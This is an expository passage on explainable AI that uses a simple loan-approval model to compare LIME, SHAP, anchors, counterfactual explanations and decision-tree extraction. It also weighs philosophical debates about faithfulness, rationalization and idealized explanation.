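# Explaining the decisions of machine learning models: what it means to know why, and how far rules of thumb can be trusted

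## What can be asked of a model's decision

Machine learning is a way of programming a computer by example. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm searches for a mathematical function, called a model, that reproduces those outcomes from the facts of each case. Lenders use models to grant or refuse credit, and courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Many models give accurate answers that nobody can explain, including the people who built them. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to explain these answers.

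Weld and Bansal, in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure with a medical example. The developer picks a target, such as whether a patient will soon die of pneumonia, and a set of input features, such as age and the presence of a cough. The output may be a yes or no, a category or a probability. The developer then splits a database of past patients into a training set and a test set. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the function, to make its errors on the training set as small as possible. The test set stays aside until the end, when the model's score on it provides an estimate of how well it will do with new patients, and no one has to understand the parameters at any stage.

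Some models are easy to read, such as one that adds up three weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of such sums and applies a nonlinear function after each one, so the effect of any single parameter depends on many others. Its developer can print every parameter, but that helps very little. Reading a million parameters aloud at one per second would take more than eleven days, and the listener still couldn't predict a decision. Trying every input is no better, since thirty yes/no features have over a billion combinations.

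People call such a model a black box, and they use the same term for a model that its owner keeps secret. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, discusses one such secret model, COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a person is to commit another crime. Journalists and researchers have argued for years, without access to the model, over whether its errors fall unfairly on Black defendants. The chapter adds that access might not settle the matter if the model has thousands or millions of parameters.

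### The loan model

Consider a lender whose model takes three yes/no features: whether the applicant's debt is low, whether income is high, and whether the job is stable. The model approves a loan when

debt is low AND (income is high OR the job is stable)

and refuses it otherwise. Three yes/no features make eight kinds of applicant; suppose that all eight are equally likely. The model approves the applicants with low debt who have a high income, a stable job or both, which makes 3 in 8. One applicant has low debt, a low income and no stable job, and the model refuses.

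A real lender's model would have far more features. Here the whole rule is visible, so anyone can check an explanation of the refusal against the rule itself.

### Five questions inside one "why"

The applicant asks why, but that word is ambiguous. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, illustrates this with a scheme of Aristotle's. "Why does this pen contain ink?" has four good answers: the pen's material keeps the ink from leaking out, containing ink is part of what makes something a pen, somebody filled it, and pens are for writing. Someone who wanted one of these answers would get no help from the others. The applicant's "why" could mean at least five different questions.

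*Which inputs mattered?* The low income and the lack of a stable job counted against the applicant, and the low debt counted in favor. The model approves 3 in 8 of all applicants, 3 in 4 of those with low debt, 1 in 2 of those with low debt and a low income, and none of those who also lack a stable job. When the inputs are considered in this order, the lack of a stable job lowers the approval rate by twice as much as the low income does, but the two figures swap if the job is considered before the income. Feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how far it pushed the output up or down, therefore needs some way to handle the order.

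*What change would have reversed the decision?* Either a high income or a stable job would have been enough. This kind of answer is called a counterfactual explanation. Debt had a large effect in the calculation above, but it isn't part of this explanation because the model would have refused this applicant at any level of debt.

*What computation produced the refusal?* The rule determines who gets a loan, but not how the program reaches that decision. One program might check debt first and consider income and job only if the debt is low. Another might give two points for low debt and one each for a high income and a stable job, and approve at three points; the applicant has two and is refused. A third might store the decision for each of the eight kinds of applicant and look it up. All three programs make the same eight decisions, so no experiment on inputs and decisions alone can tell them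 apart. Finding the mechanism, the sequence of internal computations that leads from input to output, requires looking inside the program.

*Why did training lead to that computation?* If the lender's records show that borrowers who met the rule mostly repaid and the rest mostly did not, training produced the rule because it made the fewest errors on those records. Such records can be misleading, as in a case that Weld and Bansal retell. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk, the reverse of what a physician would expect. When the researchers checked the data, they concluded that the asthma patients had typically been getting prompt and aggressive treatment for their lungs. The model did very well on the test set, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not had such care. The researchers could find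 the rule by reading the model, but they needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to explain where it came from.

*Was the refusal right?* The applicant may want to know whether they would have defaulted on the loan, or whether the refusal complies with the law and the lender's own policy. The formula can't answer either question. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and point out that a model can predict well from features that are only correlated with the real causes. The loan model may have applied its rule correctly and still refused someone who would have repaid the loan. A justification is an argument that a decision was good, and it need not describe how the decision was made. *Explainability* notes that different justifications can support opposite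 decisions on the same facts. A loan officer could justify this refusal by citing the applicant's lack of a dependable income, and could have justified an approval by citing their lack of debt.

An explanation can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's behavior over all its inputs. In the loan model, the two differ. Switching debt between low and high changes the decision for three of the four combinations of income and job, while switching income or job changes it for only one of the four combinations of the other two features. Debt is therefore the most influential feature in the model as a whole, but the only one that could not have changed this applicant's result. A lender who gave the applicant the global ranking would in effect be advising them to pay down a debt that is already low.

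### Why this rather than that

In ordinary conversation, people who ask why something happened have an alternative in mind, which narrows the question. According to Miller, most researchers on the subject hold that every why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker leaves Q unsaid. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

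The applicant's refusal has several possible foils too. If the applicant asks why the model refused rather than approved, the lender should mention both the low income and the lack of a stable job. If the applicant asks why the model approved a neighbor who also has low debt and earns just as little, the lender should mention only the job, because the neighbor has a stable one. The job is also the only relevant difference if the applicant asks why the model approved the loan last year, when the applicant had the same debt and income but still had a stable job.

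Such answers are short because they cover only the difference between the two cases. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Six legs are enough to explain why it labeled a picture a beetle instead of a spider, although a full account would also include the eyes, the wings and the absence of a stinger. Users seldom state their foil, so an explanation system has to prompt for it or infer it.

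A foil is easy to confuse with a counterfactual. The foil is an outcome that did not happen, here the approval, while the counterfactual alters a cause, here the job. People seem to imagine altered causes when they judge what caused something. In an experiment that Miller reports, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they watched two balls collide. The participants looked along the path that a ball would have taken if there had been no collision.

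Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions come from plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that answering them requires an unbroken causal chain with no foil. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites a further objection from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could accommodate the contrast if they were. The dispute makes little difference to the applicant, who clearly has a foil in mind. It matters more to an auditor who wants to know how the model works in general, which no single contrast can show.

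### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in one respect and worthless in another. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a rule, or a simple model built to imitate a complicated one, gives the same output as the original. The rule "approve whenever debt is low" agrees with the loan model on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, a fidelity of 87.5%. The exception is the applicant's own kind, which the rule would approve but the model rejects, so the rule can't explain the applicant's rejection.

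*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have perfect fidelity without being faithful. The points system reproduces all eight of the loan model's decisions, but it describes the model falsely, because the model looks up its answers in a list. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many published tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The loan model and the points system are a counterexample if "reason" refers to the mechanism.

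Plausibility is an even poorer guide to how the model works. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "You have borrowed too little to build up a credit record." The applicant's debt is low and lenders do refuse people for this reason, so the applicant has no reason to doubt the explanation. But it is false of this model, in which more debt never helps. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot detect the problem by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one.

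An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more sensible, so they would trust the model more when it was right and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

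An experiment on the model can count against an explanation. If researchers raise the applicant's debt and the model still refuses, that rules out the explanation based on the credit record. Researchers test explanations of text models in a similar way, by erasing the words an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. It cites work by Adebayo and colleagues on explanation methods whose output stayed the same after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, which showed that those methods were not describing what the model had learned.

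Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to fail on some input, because simplifying loses information. They would therefore ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Researchers still have no settled way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to the next.

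### From MYCIN to LIME

MYCIN, a 1970s medical program for identifying bacterial infections, could explain its decisions by printing the rules behind them. Its developers had acquired these rules from experts. One stated that if an organism is gram-negative and round (a coccus), there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how a doctor could type WHY when the program requested information, or HOW to see the basis for a conclusion, and get back the relevant rules in English. The program could also report what had prevented it from using the rules that would have led to a different decision. These explanations were faithful because the program reached its decisions by applying those rules, but they did not show that the rules were medically sound. *The Epistemology of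 a Rule-Based Expert System* calls rules of this kind "rules of thumb" and argues that support for them has to come from deeper knowledge about disease.

Neural networks contain no written rules, so in the 1990s researchers began to derive rules from trained networks. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a trained network and built a decision tree, a branching series of tests, that imitated its answers. On heart-disease data, the tree agreed with the network in 94.1% of test cases. It was correct in 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction of any classifier. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department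 of Defense, started a four-year program that gave the field the name XAI. Eleven teams worked on explainable systems and another worked on the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list questions that a user should be able to get answered, including "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" They judged that the older reasoning traces had fallen short because a summary of a system's inner workings does not by itself give users an explanation they can understand.

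### Five positions

Researchers disagree about what to do with a black box, a model whose workings nobody can read. One camp keeps the model and adds a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure accounts for a decision after the model has made it. Another looks for a rule of thumb, a short if-then rule or checklist that a person can apply unaided, and relies on it only after validating it by checking it against real outcomes in cases that weren't used to find it. Advocates of interpretable models would replace the black box with a model whose whole decision procedure people can read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to work out how the network itself reaches its decisions. Others would leave the workings unexplained, test how the model behaves, and require whoever uses it to justify its decisions.

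## Explaining a trained model after the fact

A program that produces post-hoc explanations typically feeds the model altered versions of a case, records the outputs and turns the record into an explanation. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the same program can explain a neural network, a collection of a thousand decision trees or a model that a company keeps secret. LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations can all work this way. They give different impressions of whether debt mattered for the refused applicant in the loan example, who has low debt, a low income and no stable job.

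### LIME: a linear stand-in near one case

The name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply around a single case. LIME first describes the case in terms that people recognize, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible, even if the model itself computes with something else. It then makes many altered copies, by deleting words, graying out patches or changing an applicant's salary, and runs the model on each one. Copies close to the original get more weight than distant ones. Last, LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one, by choosing the linear function g that minimizes

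Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black box's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's output, and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of features. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original case and σ sets the size of the neighborhood. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

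The loan model has only eight kinds of applicant, so LIME can use all of them. Code low debt, high income and a stable job as 1 and their opposites as 0, and begin by giving all eight kinds the same weight. The best-fitting surrogate is

score = −0.25 + 0.75 × low debt + 0.25 × high income + 0.25 × stable job

For this applicant the surrogate gives 0.5, while the model outputs 0. This is the surrogate's largest error on any of the eight kinds, and it occurs on the case being explained. A chart of the coefficients would make debt look three times as important as income or job. If the user asked for a single feature, LIME would return debt, although changing this applicant's debt could not have changed the decision.

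Equal weights defeat the purpose of a local method. If each changed feature instead cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the applicant counts fully, the three kinds that differ in one feature count 1/4 each, and the kind that differs in all three counts 1/64. The coefficients become 0.36 for debt and 0.64 each for income and job, and the surrogate's score for the applicant drops to about 0.10. As the neighborhood shrinks further, debt's coefficient approaches 0 and the other two approach 1. Debt has the largest coefficient only when each change multiplies the weight by more than about 0.41, and the loan model gives the user no basis for choosing a multiplier above or below that figure.

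A LIME explanation identifies the features that best predict the model's output in similar cases, assuming their effects simply add up. The result depends on which cases count as similar. When there are many features, LIME can't try every combination, so it takes a random sample, which adds another source of variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME, and *Explainability* describes LIME's scores as often unstable.

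Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of visible and hidden patches can express the reason. If the model's behavior is far from linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested it on classifiers simple enough that the words each one used were known, at most ten for any product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A second test used a classifier deliberately trained badly, on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighting. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow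 as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that LIME can expose a flaw that is easy to see once highlighted, but weaker evidence that it can expose flaws nobody planted.

### SHAP: dividing up the difference from the average

The loan model approves 3/8 of all applicants, but its output for this applicant is 0. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) calculates how much of that difference is due to each feature. As the first section showed, a feature's apparent effect depends on the order in which one considers the features, so SHAP averages the effect over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed this solution from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players.

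Write v(S) for the model's average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others vary. If F is the set of all features and |S| is the number of features in S, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the effect of learning i when one already knows S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Three features have six orders:

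| Order of consideration | Low debt | Low income | No stable job |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt, income, job | +3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| debt, job, income | +3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| income, debt, job | +1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| job, debt, income | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| income, job, debt | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| job, income, debt | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+5/24** | **−7/24** | **−7/24** |

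Every row adds up to −3/8, the gap between the baseline and the refusal, and so do the averages. Income and job get the same score because the model treats them alike.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a base value plus a score for each feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. LIME is one of the methods they considered. The first condition is that the base value and the scores must add up to the model's output, which the equal-weight surrogate failed when it gave 0.5 instead of 0. The second is that a feature missing from the input must get a score of zero. The third is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

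The proof also showed how to correct LIME by choosing weights that make its regression produce Shapley values. For three features, those weights are equal for every partial set of known features. They are infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the surrogate to match both the baseline and the actual output.

The theorem determines how to divide the difference among the features, but not which baseline to measure the difference from. If the lender compares the applicant with someone who has low debt, a high income and a stable job, instead of with the average, the same formula gives −1/2 each to income and job and 0 to debt. Debt received +5/24 earlier only because half of the population used for the average has high debt. The baseline plays the role of the foil in a why-question, and a SHAP chart is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

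The unknown features can also be varied in different ways. Lundberg and Lee define v by letting them vary as they do among people who share the applicant's known features. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes another version as widely used, in which they vary independently of the known features. The two versions agree for the loan model because its features are unrelated. In real data, income and job are correlated, so the independent version runs the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a high income with no work history. Lundberg and Lee's version can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

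The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical and most programs approximate. Even so, *Explainability* reports that SHAP, the more stable of the two methods, has largely replaced LIME and is now the most common way to explain a prediction.

### Anchors: what was enough for the decision

A reader can't tell from a list of scores which other cases it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a sentence is favorable. LIME's explanation of the prediction for one sentence suggests that the word "not" makes the prediction more positive, as it does in "not bad". A user who applied that to "not good" would be wrong.

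Ribeiro and colleagues instead propose the anchor, an if-then rule that applies to the case and nearly guarantees the model's decision whatever the other features are. An anchor's precision is how often the model makes the same decision when the rule applies, and its coverage is how often the rule applies. The researchers require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach it.

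In its simplest form, the search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. The empty rule has a precision of 5/8, the share of all applicants whom the model refuses. Adding "low income" or "no stable job" raises precision to 3/4, while adding "low debt" lowers it to 1/4. Suppose the program breaks the tie in favor of "low income". This rule covers half of all applicants, but the model approves a quarter of the people it covers, those with low debt and a stable job, so the program adds a second condition. "Low income and low debt" has a precision of only 1/2. "Low income and no stable job" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4, so the search stops there. "High debt" also has a precision of 1 and covers twice as many people, but the search can't use it because this applicant has low debt.

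The program cannot calculate precision exactly for a real model, so it estimates it from altered cases. It uses most of its queries to test the leading candidates, and stops when it can conclude, at a confidence level set by the user, that the best one has reached the threshold.

Both figures depend on how the program generates the altered cases. If only one low-income applicant in twenty had both low debt and a stable job, "low income" alone would reach 0.95 and qualify as an anchor, even though the loan model had not changed.

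An anchor is a set of facts about a case that were enough to settle the model's decision. In a model that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on data from the Lending Club website, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for a prediction that the loan would go bad. In a system that answers questions about pictures, the word "what" was enough to produce the answer "dog" for one photograph, even when the question was about the floor. An anchor like this reveals a fault more plainly than a score for each word would, because it implies a definite answer to other questions, which anyone can check by asking them.

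### Counterfactuals: what would have changed it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have led to a different result. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is told that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Such an explanation requires no knowledge of the model's internal logic.

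To find one, the program keeps the model fixed and looks for an altered case x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two cases. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The loan model approves three kinds of applicant. Two of them are one change away from the refused applicant and the third is two changes away, so the search has two equally good solutions: a high income or a stable job. A program that returned only one would hide the other, which might be the easier one to achieve. Wachter and colleagues accordingly recommend offering several different counterfactuals.

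The choice of distance can matter a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 needed an 8.4, far above the usual four-point scale. The search changed the grade-point average rather than the exam score because exam scores cover a wider range, so changing them added more to the distance. After the researchers rescaled each feature by its typical spread, the same student needed a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, up from 18.3.

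The network's counterfactuals for Black students also changed their race to white, which is evidence that race affected those predictions. But Wachter and colleagues caution that race may still have mattered even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In the loan model, for example, neither of the applicant's counterfactuals changes debt, yet debt is the most influential feature in the model as a whole.

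A counterfactual holds everything else constant, but in practice other things may change too. An applicant who finds a stable job will often earn more, and one who borrows to retrain for it may no longer have low debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the effect of such changes together. They also note that the same search produces adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, even though the classifier's label changes completely. The nearest image with a different label may therefore be useless as an explanation.

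### The rationalization objection

LIME with equal weights ranks debt first, and SHAP counts it in the applicant's favor. The anchor and the counterfactuals leave it out. Much of this disagreement arises because each method answers a different question. More fundamentally, critics of post-hoc methods argue that such explanations are rationalizations, which make a decision look reasonable without giving the real reasons for it. Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine, call the result "ersatz understanding".

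Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the objection as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the black box.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

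It follows that post-hoc explanations do not provide one. Fleisher grants the first two premises. A readable model that copied the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses this point to argue against explaining black boxes at all. Fleisher disputes the third premise.

The first two fit some methods better than others. They describe LIME exactly. But "the model would have approved you if you had had a stable job" is a true statement about the loan model, not an approximation, and a single query confirms it. The anchor "low income and no stable job" is also exactly true. The SHAP values are correct averages, but their form can mislead. A reader might expect a high income to raise the applicant's output by about 7/24, when it would raise it from 0 to 1.

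A broader version of the objection applies to all four methods. They use only inputs and outputs, so they would give identical explanations for the first section's three versions of the loan program. None of them can supply the "real reasons" for a decision if those are the steps of the computation, though a counterfactual can if they are the facts about the applicant on which the decision depended.

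### Explanations as idealized models

Fleisher's reply to the third premise comes from the philosophy of science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. No real molecules are like this, and van der Waals's more complicated equation is more accurate. Yet a student who learns the simpler law understands something new about why a heated gas expands. To explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbors, biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population. These false assumptions let them isolate the long-run advantage of returning favors. Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

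According to Fleisher, a person understands why something happened if they grasp information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it. An idealization can help by making a model simple enough to follow. It can also show that a factor is unimportant by setting it to zero, as the ideal gas law does with the attraction between molecules, or remove real influences so that one pattern stands out. Fleisher finds all three benefits in LIME. Its linear equation is simple enough to work out on paper, it grays out the parts of a picture that made no important difference, and it concentrates on small changes, which a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make. LIME's differences from the black box would then be part of what makes it useful.

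The loan model allows a direct test of this reply. The equal-weight surrogate is simple, but it gives its largest coefficient to debt, the one feature that made no difference to this applicant. A one-feature version would keep debt and set income and job, which did make a difference, to zero, which is the reverse of the flagging an idealization is supposed to do. With the narrower neighborhood, income and job get the largest coefficients, and the surrogate behaves much as Fleisher describes. The same method, applied to the same decision, can therefore produce either an idealization or a distortion, and the applicant sees a similar three-bar chart in both cases.

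The applicant could tell the two surrogates apart by comparing their outputs with the model's for this case. The model gives 0, while one surrogate gives 0.5 and the other gives 0.10. Changing the applicant's debt and running the model again would also separate them. A measure of overall fit would not help, because the equal-weight surrogate accounts for 73% of the variation in the loan model's decisions and the narrower one for 74%, each under its own weights.

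As Fleisher says, scientists know well the conditions under which the gas law is roughly right. LIME's users usually do not know when its explanations are roughly right. Ribeiro and colleagues made this complaint about LIME's coverage when they introduced anchors. Günther and colleagues have since proved that, for models of unlimited complexity, several common local explanations give no information about how the model decides other cases.

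Fleisher anticipates some of this, saying that explanation methods should meet the same standards as scientific models, including successful prediction. Fleisher admits that many current uses may not meet these standards and that successful uses may be relatively rare at the moment. The paper cites work in which LIME and SHAP rank different features as most important for the same decision, and other work showing that some methods are vulnerable to manipulation.

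That last admission matters because the third premise is only that understanding is *probably* absent. If successes are rare, the premise could be true of explanations as people now use them. But Fleisher does refute the critics' reason for the premise, since an explanation can provide understanding even if it is simpler than the black box and its outputs sometimes differ. Whether a given explanation does provide understanding has to be tested against the model.

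### The reasons people give

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends post-hoc explanations by comparing them with those people accept from each other. If a town council banned tall buildings, residents who wanted to know whether the ban was justified could in principle demand scans of the councilors' brains during the vote. But they would learn far more from two or three stated considerations, such as the council's wish to protect nearby parks. Zerilli argues that the same standard should apply when machines take over official decisions, unless there is a special reason for a stricter one.

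Zerilli holds that an explanation of a model's decision is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict what the model will do, even if it is highly idealized. The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. This works whether or not the computer literally wants anything. Similarly, "Snow indicates a wolf, and this picture has snow in it" is enough to show that a classification was unjustified, even though it does not describe the neural network's calculations.

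The comparison assumes that people's own reasons are a good standard. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, gives reason to doubt this. In one study, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their choices and offer a plausible cause instead.

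This evidence supports Zerilli against anyone who insists that an explanation give the full mechanism, since people cannot provide theirs either. *Explainability* makes a similar point about judges, who can list some of what they considered but could hardly say how they weighed it. But the evidence also weakens the standard. "This pair is better made" is brief and sounds sensible, but it fails the second of Zerilli's own two conditions, because a listener who believed it could not have predicted that moving another pair to the right would make that one the favorite.

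Zerilli asks that explanations of models predict at least as well as the reasons people give, and concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well those reasons predict. If they do as badly as they did with the stockings, this standard is very low. There is also little need to use human reasons as the standard, because a lender can rerun its model on an altered application in a moment, as often as it likes, while nobody can put a loan officer back in the same state of mind with one fact changed.

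Zerilli does recognize that more is needed when an explanation predicts poorly, when nobody can interpret a correlation, or when someone has to repair a malfunction. A more contentious case is a model that scores defendants on criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race in most datasets. Zerilli says an explanation that cited race would be partly misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. That may be true for someone who wants to know how the scores are distributed, but not for someone trying to correct the model, because race is not among the inputs and so cannot be removed.

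### The defense in medicine

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning but argue that they can still be useful. Doctors already rely on advice whose basis they cannot fully inspect, including advice from colleagues. The paper cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used a model to help them look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw maps of the areas that had influenced the model than when they saw only its output. With the maps, they were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study the paper cites, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would respond to a change in the input,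 an ability that both Fleisher and Zerilli emphasize.

The same paper also lists contrary results. In one experiment, explanations did not reduce people's tendency to defer to the machine, and in some conditions increased it. In another, people and models together did worse with explanations than without. A study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that explanations may miss spurious correlations, although they did reveal the planted snow in the wolf photographs. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that explanations help under some conditions, but that researchers do not yet know enough about which ones. They suggest precautions, such as making doctors record their own judgment before they see the model's.

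Better diagnoses are a good reason to use an explanation, but they are not evidence that it describes the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter would also improve its users' decisions. That may be enough for a radiologist, who wants to find the lesion, but the refused applicant needs the explanation to be true in at least one respect.

Hatherley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a manager who turns down an improvement to the company's systems and blames the budget, when the real motive is fear of what the change would do to the manager's own job. A lack of money may be a good justification, but it is no guide to action, because the manager would still refuse if the money became available. Similarly, an explanation of the loan decision can leave out how the program stores its rule without harming the applicant, but if it names the wrong feature, the applicant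 may spend a year changing that feature and get the same answer.

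## Extracting a rule of thumb and validating it

An explanation of one loan decision may not hold for the next applicant. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, object that a data scientist who relies on such explanations "must now validate each prediction made". They propose extracting a single decision tree that imitates the whole model and examining the tree instead.

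Advocates of rules of thumb take this argument further. They argue that people can read a short rule taken from a black box, test it once on real cases, and then apply it without the model. Nobody can read the black box itself, so people have to trust it afresh at each prediction. Measuring its accuracy on a test set doesn't remove the need for trust, because the score is an average over cases like past ones. Someone who has read "approve if debt is low" knows what the rule will do with every possible applicant, including kinds that were missing from the test set.

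An extracted rule can be used to check a model or to replace it. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, mainly proposes that experts check the extracted decision tree and that the organization deploy the original model if the tree's reasoning looks sound. The researchers also interviewed 17 people who work with predictive models or plan to. Some in finance and healthcare, who must answer to legal authorities for each decision, wanted to discard the model and use the tree. The tree's predictions must closely match the model's if experts use it to check the model, but if it replaces the model, they must be correct whether or not they match.

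### Extraction by querying the model

To extract rules, the program in *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) estimates how the features are distributed in the training data, generates new cases with roughly the same distribution, runs the black box on each one, and fits a rule list to the results. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. TREPAN, the program behind Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree, works similarly.

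At each step, a tree-building program chooses the question that best separates the approvals from the refusals. In the loan model, asking about debt leaves one group that the model always refuses and another that it approves 3/4 of the time. Asking about income separates them much less well, leaving groups with approval rates of 1/2 and 1/4, and asking about the job does no better. The program therefore asks about debt first. If the user allows only one question, the rule of thumb is "approve if debt is low". With two more questions, about income and then the job, the tree copies the model exactly.

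The invented cases matter because real ones run out quickly. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) trained on 404 patients to predict their risk of diabetes. Five yes/no questions that each split the group evenly would leave about 13 patients in each branch, too few to choose a sixth question reliably. The program instead generated 1,000 new cases for every branch and labeled them with the forest. On each of 12 other problems, this method produced trees with higher fidelity than a standard tree-building algorithm did.

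The extracted trees also varied from one run to the next. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest, using 20,000 new cases per branch, only 67% of the questions in corresponding positions were identical. With an older extraction method, the figure was 25%. Some of the mismatches may have been slightly different cutoffs for the same feature, but a reader with only one tree can't tell which of its branches would appear again in a second extraction.

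### Extraction from the weights

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, derive rules from a neural network's parameters without querying it. Their method suits networks whose inputs are categories and whose neurons each add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The loan model would fit in a single neuron of this kind:

2 × low debt + high income + stable job − 2

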